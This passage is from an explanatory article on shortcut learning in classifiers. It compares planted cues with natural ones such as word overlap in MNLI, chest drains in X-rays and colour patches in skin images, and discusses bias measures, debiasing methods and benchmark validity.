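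Adding one shortcut can also reduce reliance on another. *MiMu* (2025) compares networks trained on a nine-class version of ImageNet with shortcuts in the background, in a watermark or in both. On images with mixed-up backgrounds, networks trained with only the background shortcut did worst, those trained with only the watermark did best, and those trained with both fell in between. The networks trained with both therefore seem to have relied partly on the watermark instead of the background.

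## How strong, common and redundant are the cues in natural data?

The digit appears in every stacked image and indicates the right label on at least 95% of training images. Kuang and colleagues found that cues in natural datasets are both much weaker and much less common than in datasets with planted cues. Counts from text and medical images are more varied. Some natural cues are strong but very rare, while at least one appears in over 40% of examples and is never wrong.

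### Bias magnitude and bias prevalence

Kuang and colleagues measure each value of a cue separately, because some values can be much more informative than others. In COCO, a large collection of web photographs, skateboards appear mostly with men. The presence of a skateboard is therefore a strong hint about a person's gender, but its absence indicates very little.

The bias magnitude of a cue value a is a Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It compares the labels in the whole dataset with the labels among examples that have the value a:

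magnitude(a) = sum over labels y of P(y) log(P(y) / P(y|a)).

A value that doesn't change the distribution of labels has a magnitude of zero, which corrects for labels that are common anyway. For example, if 95% of all birds in a dataset are landbirds, a background on which 95% of the birds are landbirds is not a cue. The magnitude also captures changes that a comparison of uncertainty would miss. If the labels split 90:10 overall but 10:90 among examples with the cue, the uncertainty is the same in both, but the magnitude is 1.76 with natural logarithms.

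For two equally common classes and a cue with agreement rate r, the magnitude is -½ log(4r(1 - r)). The term inside the logarithm is the relative gradient that Qiu and colleagues calculated, so in this case a larger magnitude means a weaker training signal for the harder feature. The magnitude is 0.83 at r = 95% and grows without limit as r approaches 100%.

Bias prevalence is the share of examples whose cue value exceeds a threshold in magnitude. Kuang and colleagues set a low threshold of 0.1, which a cue in a balanced two-class dataset passes once r reaches about 71%. Even so, prevalence was only 0.08 for gender and skateboards in COCO and 0.15 for race and risk level in COMPAS, compared with 1 in the planted benchmarks.

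### Does a common cue need balanced data?

Kuang and colleagues argue that we should expect low prevalence in natural data. If 10% of X-rays show a disease and 50% contain some marker, at least four fifths of the images with the marker must be free of the disease, so the marker can't be a strong sign of it. A cue's values can all be strongly predictive only if each is about as common as the label it indicates.

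Their first proposition makes this exact for two labels and two cue values. They measure a cue value's strength as a fraction of the largest shift it could cause, so in a balanced dataset a strength of 0.5 corresponds to r = 75% and 0.9 to r = 95%. The table uses the bounds from their proof to give the range in which a cue value's frequency must lie for both values to pass the threshold.

| Threshold | The label it indicates makes up 50% | The label it indicates makes up 10% |
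|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9% to 91% | 1% to 53% |
| 0.5 | 33% to 67% | 5% to 18% |
| 0.9 | 47% to 53% | 9% to 11% |

The frequencies have to match closely only when the threshold is high. For balanced labels, the KL threshold of 0.1 corresponds to about 0.43 on this scale, which allows a cue value to appear in anywhere from 30% to 70% of examples. The proposition explains why a cue as strong as those in planted benchmarks is unlikely to be strong in all its values, but not why prevalence is so low at the threshold Kuang and colleagues used.

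The second proposition covers datasets in which the frequencies match but are unequal. As one label becomes rarer, the magnitude of the cue value that indicates it rises, while the magnitude of the common value falls towards zero. For a cue at 0.9 of its maximum strength, the two magnitudes are 1.85 and 0.14 when the labels split 10:90, and 2.04 and 0.07 when they split 5:95. Measured prevalence therefore stays at 1 until the rarer label makes up about 7% of the data, then drops suddenly to 0.07.

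Kuang and colleagues call examples below the threshold "bias-neutral", but a network can still be confident about them. At a 5:95 split, the common cue value goes with the common label 99.5% of the time, so a network can be confident on nearly all those examples, mostly because the label is common. Their gradient then fades as it would with a strong cue. In a balanced dataset, by contrast, neutral examples lack the cue, which leaves the network uncertain and so preserves the training signal.

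The measurements are also limited. Besides COCO and COMPAS, Kuang and colleagues plot five natural datasets, usually with one pair of attributes each. One of the five, CelebA, counts against their claim because, as they acknowledge, heavy make-up and gender are related in nearly the same way as label and cue in the planted benchmarks. Income and race in a census dataset, and credit risk and age in a German dataset, do not follow that pattern.

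A prevalence figure also covers only the attribute that someone has labelled. A photograph without a skateboard may contain a helmet, a tie or a handbag, any of which could also be a cue to gender. If a dataset had ten independent cues that each appeared in 8% of examples, 57% of the examples would contain at least one of them, and with thirty such cues, 92% would. Most examples can therefore contain a cue even when each cue is rare.

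### Word overlap in pairs of sentences

In natural language inference, a network reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis (entailment), contradicts it or does neither. One shortcut is to answer "entailment" whenever every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise. This gives the right answer for the premise "The judge was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge", but the wrong answer if the premise is changed to "The actor was paid by the judge".

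McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, counted how often this shortcut and two narrower versions are right in the training set of MNLI, a widely used collection of such pairs. The first version applies only when the hypothesis is an unbroken run of words from the premise, and the second only when that run is also a complete grammatical unit.

| Shortcut | Supporting examples | Contradicting examples | Wrong when it applies |
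|---|---|---|---|
| All words appear in the premise | 2,158 | 261 | 10.8% |
| Unbroken run of words | 1,274 | 72 | 5.3% |
| Complete grammatical unit | 1,004 | 58 | 5.5% |

*Generalization in NLI* (2021) reports a training set of 393,000 pairs, so full word overlap has a prevalence of only 0.6%. If the three labels are equally common, knowing about the overlap raises the best possible accuracy by only about half a percentage point. But the cue is strong where it occurs, with a bias magnitude of at least 0.89, slightly more than that of a planted cue with r = 95% and two balanced classes.

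The contradicting examples may be even less effective than one would expect from their number. In 133 of the 261, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". McCoy and colleagues point out that a network could handle these by learning a second shortcut, treating such a negation as a sign of contradiction. That would leave only 128 examples to show that word order matters.

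In 2019, McCoy and colleagues tested whether networks used the shortcuts by writing pairs in which every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise. Four networks trained on MNLI nearly always answered "entailment". When that answer was wrong, their accuracy was below 10% in most cases, compared with 50% for guessing. BERT, one of the four, had been pretrained on a large amount of text. It was right on 39% of pairs like the premise "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" with the hypothesis "The actor saw the doctor", but on none of the pairs in which the subject and object were swapped.

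A cue present in 0.6% of examples seems too rare to have this effect through its own influence on the gradient. The strict definition probably understates how common the cue is. Every pair has some overlap, and if entailed hypotheses generally share more words with their premises, the network can learn a graded version of the cue from the whole dataset. Complete overlap would then be its most extreme value. Measured prevalence thus depends on what a researcher counts as having the cue, a choice that is easy for a planted digit but often arbitrary for a natural cue.

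### Chest drains in X-rays

Doctors often treat a pneumothorax (a lung collapsed by air leaking into the space around it) with a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out and is easy to see on an X-ray. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) studied a network trained on CXR14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. A radiologist on the team found drains in 80% of the pneumothorax images in the test set. The network's AUC for pneumothorax was 0.94 with a drain but only 0.77 without one. Part of this gap may come from the labels, which Oakden-Rayner and colleagues consider more accurate for images with drains.

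*Pneumothorax and chest tube classification on chest x-rays* (2020) cites a similar figure of over 70% for another dataset. Both figures are the share of pneumothorax images that contain a drain. As with butterflies and flowers, how well the cue predicts the label depends instead on the opposite share, which here is the share of images with a drain that show a pneumothorax. Calculating it requires drain labels for images without a pneumothorax.

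*Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) gives the full counts for the official CXR14 test set.

| | Pneumothorax | No pneumothorax |
|---|---|---|
| Drain | 1,692 | 10,494 |
| No drain | 973 | 12,437 |

Drains appear in 48% of these images. They appear in 63% of the images with a pneumothorax, which is lower than Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found, and in 46% of the rest. A drain therefore raises the probability of a pneumothorax only from 10.4% to 13.9%. If we predict pneumothorax whenever there is a drain and no pneumothorax otherwise, the conflict rate q is 45%. Always answering "no pneumothorax" is right 90% of the time, and knowing whether there is a drain does not improve on that. The bias magnitudes for drain and no drain are both below 0.01, so the bias prevalence is zero by Kuang and colleagues' measure.

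Such a weak cue is hard to reconcile with the large gap in AUC, and there is good reason to doubt the drain labels. Cheplygina, Damgaard and colleagues (2023), in *Augmenting Chest X-ray Datasets with Non-Expert Annotations*, labelled drains by hand, but only in pneumothorax images. A detector they trained on those labels reached an AUC of about 0.90 against a radiologist's labels, which also covered only pneumothorax images. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025) used a detector trained in the same way to label the images without a pneumothorax. The detector was not trained on such images, so it may have mistaken other tubes for drains. Pedersen and colleagues looked at five images and found the opposite error in three, which had a drain despite the label "no drain".

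The result is very sensitive to these errors. If only a tenth of the 10,494 drain labels were correct, 62% of images with a drain would show a pneumothorax, instead of 14%. The drain's bias magnitude would be about 0.58, and the prevalence of bias would rise from zero to 0.11. The available counts are therefore not enough to determine how predictive drains are in CXR14, even though drains are one of the most closely studied natural shortcuts.

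Pedersen and colleagues later found a smaller performance gap between images with and without drains. They trained simple classifiers on the internal features of MedCLIP, a network that had learned from X-rays and medical text. The AUC was 0.840 for images with a drain and 0.812 for images without. Both the network and the drain labels differ from those in the 2019 study, so the smaller gap does not show that newer networks generally rely less on drains.

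Researchers sometimes remove the uncertainty by setting the correlation themselves. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) selected X-rays so that 75% of pneumothorax images had a drain and 75% of the others did not. It used only the CheXpert images on which its drain detector was most confident. With balanced classes, this gives r = 75% and q = 25%, and both cue values have a magnitude of 0.14, so the prevalence is 1 at a threshold of 0.1. The drains are real, but the relation between cue and label is as symmetrical as in a planted dataset.

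### Colour patches next to moles

The coloured patches in the skin-lesion images that Le and colleagues used are easier to count. *Interpretations are Useful* (Rieger, Singh and colleagues, 2019) reports patches in about half of the benign images and none of the malignant ones in a dataset from the ISIC skin-imaging archive. *Regularizing Explanations in Bayesian Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) reports 9,209 patches among 19,370 benign images and 2,284 malignant images in nearly the same data.

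The patch has a prevalence of 43% and a conflict rate of zero where it appears. Its bias magnitude is infinite, because the probability of a malignant lesion falls to zero when there is a patch. Without a patch, that probability rises only from 10.5% to 18.4%, a magnitude of 0.02. Bias prevalence at the 0.1 threshold is therefore 0.43, almost three times the figure for COMPAS.

Even so, most of the information about the label must still come from the lesion. Always answering "benign" is right 89.5% of the time, and a network that uses only the patch can't do better, since images without a patch are usually benign too. If the lesion determines the diagnosis, it can still add 0.40 bits per image, compared with 0.49 bits if there were no patches. The relative gradient towards the lesion is 0.91, by the same calculation as for planted cues.

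Giving both classes equal weight in training, a common remedy for rare classes, makes a cue in the common class more useful to the network. With this weighting, which Rieger and colleagues used, the patch alone can reach a weighted accuracy of 74%, and the relative gradient falls to 0.69.

Rieger and colleagues also trained one network on all the images and another only on those without patches. On test images without patches, the AUCs were 0.87 and 0.88 respectively. The patches therefore did little harm to lesion classification, as expected when so much of the gradient remains. However, they trained only the last few layers of a network already trained on ImageNet, so the patches could have little effect on the features themselves.

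The network in *Regularizing Explanations in Bayesian Convolutional Neural Networks* relied on the patches much more. After the researchers removed the patches from benign images, it classified those images no better than chance. The removal may itself have left traces that caused errors.

### Cues that identify the source

The patches always predict the label correctly because they identify where an image came from. *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients* (2025) reports that they come from a study of moles in children, in which researchers placed the patches next to healthy lesions. When a dataset combines several collections, any feature specific to one collection predicts the label as well as the collection itself does, so a marker specific to an all-benign collection appears only in benign images.

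The metal tokens in chest X-rays work in a similar way, because they reveal the hospital. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, tested networks on 158,323 X-rays from three institutions to see whether they still worked at hospitals they had not trained on. Even if a marker identifies the hospital perfectly, how well it predicts pneumonia depends on how much the pneumonia rate differs between hospitals. If two hospitals contribute equally many images and have rates of 30% and 1%, the marker provides 0.14 of the 0.62 bits needed to determine the label, but no information about which patients within either hospital have pneumonia.

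Early datasets for detecting COVID-19 came closer to containing a perfect cue. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, networks lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from other hospital systems. The researchers had expected fewer shortcuts in a second dataset, from a single region, but networks trained on it also did well on X-rays from that dataset and poorly on others. *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* suggests one way this can happen. If a hospital examines all its COVID-19 patients with one machine in a dedicated ward, a network can identify them from the machine's image noise alone.

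The make of scanner can be a cue for one disease but not for another. PadChest, a collection of X-rays from a Spanish hospital, contains almost equal numbers of images from two makes of scanner. In Pedersen and colleagues' training set, 219 of the 248 pneumothorax images (88%) came from the Philips scanner. An enlarged heart was about as common in Philips images (9.3%) as in the others (8.7%).

Only 0.64% of Philips images show a pneumothorax, because the condition is so rare in this dataset, so the scanner is a weaker cue than the 88% suggests. The table compares it with the other natural cues. It groups labels into entailment and non-entailment, and assumes that a third of the MNLI pairs are entailments.

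| Cue and the label it indicates | Examples with the cue | Label's share of all examples | Label's share where the cue is present | Bias magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full word overlap, entailment | 0.6% | 33% | 89% | 0.89 |
| Chest drain, pneumothorax (doubtful labels) | 48% | 10.4% | 13.9% | 0.005 |
| Philips scanner, pneumothorax | 50% | 0.36% | 0.64% | 0.0007 |
| Colour patch, benign lesion | 43% | 89.5% | 100% | Infinite |

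These magnitudes do not support a general rule that natural cues are weak. The measure can also understate a cue when the label is rare. A pneumothorax is more than seven times as common on the Philips scanner as on the other scanner, but the magnitude is almost zero because nearly all images from both scanners lack one. If training gave both classes equal weight, predictions based on the scanner alone would be right 69% of the time.

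Source cues also occur in ordinary photographs. *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (Carter, Jain and colleagues, 2020) cites 2019 work by Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues, who found that networks relied on source tags (text showing where a picture came from) and on artificial padding around images. The watermark on ImageNet's carton images is a similar cue. Such a tag may appear in only part of a class, but it hardly ever appears in other classes unless the same source also supplied pictures for them.

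### How much do natural features overlap?

Redundancy is harder to measure than strength or prevalence, because it requires knowing two features of the same examples. Carter and colleagues approached it indirectly in 2020 by testing how few pixels a network needs. Using a trained network, they repeatedly blanked out the pixel in a CIFAR-10 image whose removal least reduced the network's confidence in its answer, until only 5% remained, about 51 of 1,024 pixels. They then trained and tested new networks on only these remaining pixels. For comparison, they also kept a random 5% of each image.

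| Network | Full images | Selected 5% of pixels | Random 5% of pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.5% | 92.5% | 50.3% |
| ResNet18 | 95.2% | 95.0% | 51.3% |
| VGG16 | 93.7% | 92.6% | 53.7% |

People who looked at the selected pixels named the right class only 19% of the time. On ImageNet, networks trained on a selected 10% of the pixels reached 71.4% accuracy, compared with about 77% for the same type of network trained on full images. The pixels that mattered were often near the border or in the background. For a pizza, they traced the plate and the table, and for a giant panda, they included bamboo.

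The first network used the whole CIFAR-10 image to select 5% of its pixels, keeping those that best supported its own prediction. The selection can therefore pass that prediction on to the next network, so the result doesn't establish that the other 95% of each image is redundant. Carter and colleagues based the selection on the first network's prediction instead of the true label, which keeps the true label from leaking. But the prediction was correct for more than nine in ten images, so leaking it would help almost as much.

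The random pixels avoid this problem. About 51 pixels chosen without regard to the content are enough for roughly 50% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing. Much of this probably comes from neighbouring pixels having similar colours, which is closer to replication than to redundancy between separate features. For example, a few scattered pixels reveal that a picture is mostly blue, but not whether the shape and colour cues fail on the same images.

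Carter and colleagues also found that the selected pixels are specific to one network. A ResNet18 classified its own selections with 94.8% accuracy, but a second ResNet18 with different starting weights reached only 25.8% on them. They take this as a sign that different networks rely on different, independent signals, which would fit Allen-Zhu and Li's account of images with several sufficient features. However, networks trained on full images generally do badly when most of an image is blank, and scored about 10% on random pixels. The second network may therefore have failed because the images were unlike those it was trained on, even if it used similar features in complete images.

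Better evidence of redundancy comes from attempts to remove source cues. *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* removed large age differences between patient groups, traces of low-resolution files and differences in lung position, but networks still found cues to the source. In PadChest, images from one scanner have both a characteristic noise pattern and a letter "R" in the corner, and Pedersen and colleagues could not tell which the network had learned. Cues from the same source tend to appear and disappear together, so once a network has learned one, the others add little information.

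The three shortcuts that McCoy and colleagues counted are among the few natural cues whose overlap can be calculated. Each narrower shortcut applies only where the broader one does, so whenever the narrower one is wrong, the broader one is wrong too. Of the 2,419 pairs with full word overlap, 1,346 also have the words in an unbroken run. The word-overlap shortcut is right on 95% of those and 82% of the rest, so an unbroken run adds some information. Whether the run is also a complete grammatical unit adds almost none, because the shortcut is right about 95% of the time whether it is or not.

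The COCO, COMPAS, drain and patch figures each describe a single cue. They don't measure how often two natural cues fail on the same examples, or how much the intended feature would add once a network had learned all the easy ones. Measuring these would take a natural dataset with several cues labeled on every example, and a measure of how reliably the intended feature indicates the label.

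## Do results from planted cues predict what happens on natural data?

Some researchers argue that planted benchmarks overstate the harm from shortcuts, because natural data rarely contains a cue that appears in every image and almost always matches the label. Defenders reply that planting a cue isolates a real mechanism, which the usual tests on natural data are too weak to reveal. Both can be right, since a mechanism may be general and still do little harm in a typical dataset. In practice, the two sides disagree about how much a good score on a natural test should reassure anyone.

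### When most images lack the cue

Wang, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Real World Debiasing*, tested the doubters' case on handwritten digits, where the easy cue was colour, and on small photographs, where it was a visual corruption. They built three versions of each dataset. The first has a strong cue in every image, as existing benchmarks do. The second has a strong cue in only a few images, like the skateboards in COCO, and the third has a weak, uncommon cue, as in COMPAS.

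With ordinary training, the cue reduced accuracy far less when most images lacked it. Networks trained without a cue scored 94.1% on the digits and 67.9% on the photographs. With a strong cue in every image, accuracy on images that contradicted the cue was 45.6 points lower for digits and 38.5 points lower for photographs. When the strong cue was uncommon, accuracy was 8.9 and 12.0 points lower. The gradient calculations predict this, because images without the cue keep supplying a gradient for the harder feature.

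Methods designed to correct for the cue often made matters worse. Wang and colleagues tested a popular approach that first trains an auxiliary network to rely on easy features, then trains the main network with extra weight on the images the auxiliary network gets wrong. If the two networks' losses on an image are L_aux and L_main, the image's weight is

L_aux / (L_aux + L_main).

The table shows one such method's accuracy on images that contradict the cue. In the last column, the auxiliary network received only scrambled images.

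| Training data | Ordinary training | Reweighted | Reweighted, with scrambling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, strong cue in every image | 48.5% | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Digits, strong but uncommon cue | 85.2% | 58.0% | 90.6% |
| Digits, weak and uncommon cue | 91.1% | 68.4% | 91.0% |
| Photographs, strong cue in every image | 29.4% | 35.3% | 37.1% |
| Photographs, strong but uncommon cue | 55.9% | 47.7% | 54.8% |
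| Photographs, weak and uncommon cue | 62.5% | 55.0% | 62.0% |

The method depends on the auxiliary network learning only the cue. When most images have no informative cue, that network learns the digit shapes from them, and its loss on those images becomes small. Suppose its loss is 0.1 on a neutral image and 3 on a contradicting one, while the main network's loss is 0.5 on both. The neutral image then gets a weight of 0.17 and the contradicting one 0.86, so the main network learns little from the neutral images, although they are the majority and show the digit without a misleading colour.

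Scrambling the pixels or patches destroys the shapes but preserves the colours, so the auxiliary network can learn only the cue. Scrambling repaired most of the damage, but when the cue was uncommon it beat ordinary training in only one of the four cases. It also requires knowing which feature is intended and being able to destroy that feature without destroying the cue. It might destroy a cue that depends on shape, such as the outline of a chest drain.

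Wang and colleagues conclude that existing methods cannot handle real-world biases. Their tests were narrower, because every cue was planted and only its distribution imitated natural data. The reweighting method also lost 24 points on digits with no cue, so its failure tells us about the method rather than how much networks rely on natural cues. The scores from ordinary training are better evidence that full prevalence exaggerates the harm.

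*An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) reports a similar result for clinical data with planted correlations. Specialised training methods clearly beat ordinary training only when the correlation was so extreme that ordinary networks relied on the cue completely and did worse than chance once the correlation reversed.

### The same correlation with a smaller patch

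The severity of a planted dataset depends on more than its agreement rate. In *Towards Mitigating Spurious Correlations in the Wild*, Joshi, Yang and colleagues (2023) put handwritten digits on coloured patches, with an agreement rate of r = 99.5%, and varied only the size of the patch. Worst-group accuracy was 0% with a large patch, 66.0% with a medium one and 97.0% with a small one. It was also higher when the coloured pixels could fall anywhere in a wide area (86.4%) than when they stayed in a narrow one (44.6%).

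The same correlation can therefore cause complete failure or almost none. A planted cue that fills the whole background with colour is a severe case, whatever the agreement rate. But natural backgrounds are often large too, so this result doesn't show that natural cues are harmless.

Planted datasets are too easy in another respect. Barsbey and colleagues describe a perfectly informative harder feature beside an imperfect cue as one of the most canonical cases in this research, but natural datasets contain mislabelled images, so even the harder feature doesn't predict every label. In an experiment by Joshi and colleagues that trained on equal numbers from every group, mislabelling 0.1% of the digits reduced worst-group accuracy from 76.8% to 64.2%. A mislabelled digit usually looks like an image that contradicts the cue. Only 0.5% of the images really do, so the mislabelled ones make up about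 a sixth of the apparent contradictions, and equal sampling repeats them as often as the real ones.

Natural cues also tend to be shared between classes. *Spawrious* (Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues, 2023) used an image generator to make realistic pictures of four dog breeds against six backgrounds. In one set of tasks, each breed has its own background in 87% to 97% of the training images and a background common to all breeds in the rest. At test time, each breed appears on another breed's background, which never happens in training. An ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-18 with ordinary training scored 66% to 72%, compared with 25% for guessing.

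In the other set of tasks, two breeds share two backgrounds, the other two breeds share two different ones, and the pairs swap backgrounds at test time. Knowing the background in training leaves one bit of uncertainty about the breed, compared with at most 0.26 bits in the tasks with one background per breed. Yet accuracy was between 47% and 73%, and on the two harder versions it was well below the scores for one background per breed. The remaining bit concerns only which breed of the pair a picture shows. The background perfectly predicts the pair in training, and a measure of the uncertainty left about the whole label can fail to show this.

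### Photographs with a chosen correlation

The best evidence that results from planted cues carry over to natural data comes from experiments that use natural photographs but control how often the cue matches the label. Hermann and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on Waterbirds images in which the bird indicated the right label 99% of the time, and varied how often the background did. As the background became more predictive, accuracy rose on images where bird and background agreed and fell sharply on images where they disagreed. The pattern was the same for celebrity portraits, with "attractive" as the label and smiling as the cue.

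The best classifier would change much less. If the bird and background cues are wrong independently of each other and the bird is more reliable, that classifier goes by the bird whenever the two disagree. The networks therefore relied on the background more than its predictivity justified.

Hermann and colleagues then altered the photographs without changing how often the background matched the label. Networks classified more images by the bird when the bird was larger, and when the background was grey, blurred, noisy or partly missing. They had found the same effect of availability with coloured circles and squares. But some of the changes may have reduced the background's real predictivity as well as its availability, because a network may be unable to tell land from water under heavy noise or with eight of the nine background patches removed.

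The training sets had at most 1,200 images, and the networks in the main comparison started from random weights. Joshi and colleagues found that such networks barely learn to recognise the birds in Waterbirds. Even with equal numbers of training images from all four groups, worst-group accuracy was about 51%, no better than guessing. A network that can't reliably recognise the bird should rely on the background, so part of the excess reflects the difficulty of the birds and the shortage of data.

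Joshi and colleagues built a larger dataset from ImageNet to avoid this problem. It has 10,500 training images in each of four classes: landbirds, waterbirds, small dogs and big dogs. Most landbirds appear on land, most waterbirds on water, most small dogs indoors and most big dogs outdoors. The images keep their original backgrounds, but the researchers selected them so that about 5% contradict the cue.

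A ResNet-18 trained from random weights recognised 79% to 90% of the images in the common groups, but only 8% of small dogs outdoors, 10% of big dogs indoors, 12% of waterbirds on land and 33% of landbirds on water. Three of these scores are far below the 25% expected from guessing, so the network was following the background, not just failing to recognise the animal. In the stacked digits and vehicles, a conflict rate of 5% was enough for the network to learn the harder feature.

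Another part of the gap arises because each rare group has only 500 different images. Training on equal numbers from every group raised worst-group accuracy from 9.5% to 41.1%, or to 49.1% with randomly altered copies of the images. Both results are still far below the accuracy on the common groups, because repeating images doesn't supply new examples of the animal. Retraining only the last layer reached 42.6%, so much of the recoverable loss came from features that the network had learned but underused.

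### Why a small drop is weak evidence of safety

Results from standard natural tests look more reassuring. *Accuracy on the Line* compared many networks on ordinary test data and on shifted data, such as new satellite images or wildlife photographs. Networks that were more accurate on the ordinary data were generally more accurate on the shifted data too, and the relationship was nearly linear. If networks were gaining accuracy from shortcuts that fail after a shift, the more accurate ones should often have done worse on the shifted data. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2021) also found that carefully tuned ordinary training did better on average than methods designed for shifted data.

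Such results are reassuring only if the shift changes how the cue relates to the label. The table uses the two noisy features described earlier to show how large that change must be. It compares a classifier that uses only the harder feature with one that also uses the cue, as the cue's relation to the label reverses on a growing share of test examples.

| Test examples with the relation reversed | Harder feature only | Both features |
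|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 95% |
| 10% | 90% | 92% |
| 16% | 90% | 90% |
| 50% (cue unrelated to the label) | 90% | 79% |
| 100% | 90% | 63% |

At a reversal rate of 10%, the classifier that uses the cue loses only three points and still beats the other. A graph of many such classifiers would slope upwards, but it wouldn't show that some of them would fall to 63% after a full reversal. The drop depends on both how much a classifier relies on the cue and how much the cue changes, so a test that measures only the drop can't separate the two.

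Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, derived the conditions under which a shift reveals reliance on a cue, and proved that the upward line disappears under those conditions. One such condition, given in *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, is that the cue's correlation with the label must reverse or its signal must become weak enough relative to noise. Most of the leading datasets that Salaudeen and colleagues audited still showed the line, which suggests that those datasets cannot test for shortcuts. The audited datasets came from DomainBed and WILDS, two widely used collections, according to Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025).

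Many natural datasets test something other than shortcut learning. *OoD Bench* (2022) distinguishes shifts that bring new kinds of image from shifts in how a cue relates to the label, and notes that much research has used datasets dominated by the first kind of shift. Camelyon17, a dataset used in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025), has training images of tissue from three hospitals and test images from a fourth. A staining pattern that helped a network at the first three hospitals may mislead it at the fourth, or may be absent there.

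Averages can also hide failures. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched standard shifted test sets and found coherent subsets, some containing more than half of the test set, on which networks with higher ordinary accuracy did worse. Small subsets could have other causes, such as mislabelled images that accurate networks are marked wrong for classifying correctly, but label errors are unlikely to explain half a test set.

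These results don't show how often cues reverse once a network is in use. Most real shifts could still be mild, in which case using the cue usually helps. The audit removes a reason for confidence, but estimating the harm would require data on how natural cues change between places and over time. For a medical system, even a rare reversal could matter more than the average case.

Looking at examples that contradict the cue avoids some of these problems. *UNMASK* (2026) describes a check that measures how often a text classifier gives the label a cue suggests on examples where the cue is present but the label contradicts it, and compares this with the rate on examples without the cue. But the check uses training examples, so a classifier that had memorised the exceptions could pass it and still follow the cue on new text.

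### Rankings that do not carry over

Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, compared published worst-group accuracies and found that methods that did well on one benchmark often did not do well on another. This suggests that planted and natural benchmarks do not measure the same weakness. Scores on Waterbirds and CelebA were only mildly correlated, and scores on Waterbirds and NICO++, a collection of photographs in varied settings, were negatively correlated. Last-layer retraining was the best method on Waterbirds and the second-worst on NICO++.

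To find out why, Bell and colleagues measured how much of each benchmark's difficulty comes from the cue. They trained one network in the ordinary way and another with rare groups weighted up so that relying on the cue became costly. For the worst-scoring group, they calculated

K = log(probability of the true labels under the reweighted network / probability under the ordinary network).

A high K means that discouraging reliance on the cue helps a great deal. As expected, making the cue in Waterbirds or CelebA more predictive raised K, as did adding noise to the birds. Adding noise to the backgrounds lowered it.

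K was 1.32 for Waterbirds and -0.47 for NICO++, so the two benchmarks pose different problems, which makes their opposite rankings less surprising. CelebA had the highest value, 2.39, and its correlation between hair colour and gender is natural rather than planted. CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, scored 1.35, about the same as Waterbirds. These figures count against the general claim that planted benchmarks are more severe than natural data, although researchers may have adopted CelebA as a benchmark because its correlation is so strong.

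A low K is harder to interpret. The network may not use the cue, or reweighting may have failed to stop the network from using it, which can happen when the rare groups are small enough to memorise. K also covers only the labelled cue. MultiNLI, the collection of sentence pairs with the word-overlap shortcut, scored -0.15, but this isn't evidence against a shortcut outside the benchmark's groups.

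Bell and colleagues suggest choosing the method that performs best on the benchmark whose K is closest to the target dataset's. For six of eight datasets, this gave better worst-group accuracy than choosing the method with the best average over all benchmarks. Some gains were tiny, such as a rise from 58.65% to 59.25% on Dollar Street, a collection of photos of household objects from around the world.

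### When one group is harder than another

A model can have a low worst-group score even when the data contain no shortcut. Bell and Sagun (2023), in *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities*, combined two tasks of unequal difficulty, such as telling flowers from aquatic mammals and telling medium-sized mammals from carnivores. Each class contained equal numbers of images from both tasks, so knowing which task an image came from gave no information about its label.

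They first trained a separate network on each task and measured the gap in accuracy. Then they trained one network on both. If the gap is d̃ with separate training and d with joint training, the amplification factor is

k = d / d̃.

Across 30 combinations, k was 1.19 ± 0.12 for a ResNet-18, so a gap of 10 points between separate networks would become about 12 points in a joint one. This effect is modest, and LeNet, a much simpler network, did not show it. Its k was 0.84, perhaps because it did poorly on both tasks.

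Bell and Sagun found a similar pattern in FairFace, a collection of face photographs, after equalising the number of images and the distribution of ages across racial groups. A network that estimated age did worst on faces labelled as Black, and joint training widened most of the gaps between that group and the others. Collecting about 60% more images of the disadvantaged group narrowed the gaps, and sampling its existing images twice as often narrowed them by less.

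In natural data, the images that contradict a cue may also be harder to classify for other reasons, for example because a dog outdoors is further from the camera. A low worst-group score would then be only partly due to the cue, which is a reason to train a comparison network on each group alone. Planted benchmarks usually avoid this problem by making the harder feature equally hard in every group.

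### What pretraining and size change

Most precisely controlled experiments with planted cues train small networks from random weights, whereas most practical image classifiers start from pretrained weights. The choice of starting weights can affect results more than the cue does. With ordinary training on Waterbirds, Joshi and colleagues' best worst-group accuracy was 80.1% from pretrained weights and 23.5% from random weights. Much of the ability to recognise the birds comes from ImageNet, as the last-layer experiments also showed.

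A Waterbirds score for a pretrained network is therefore a fair test for someone who plans to adapt such a network, but a poor test of whether a cue prevents learning. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024) warns that supervised pretraining on ImageNet can also leak information about the test data, and recommends pretraining without labels or starting from random weights.

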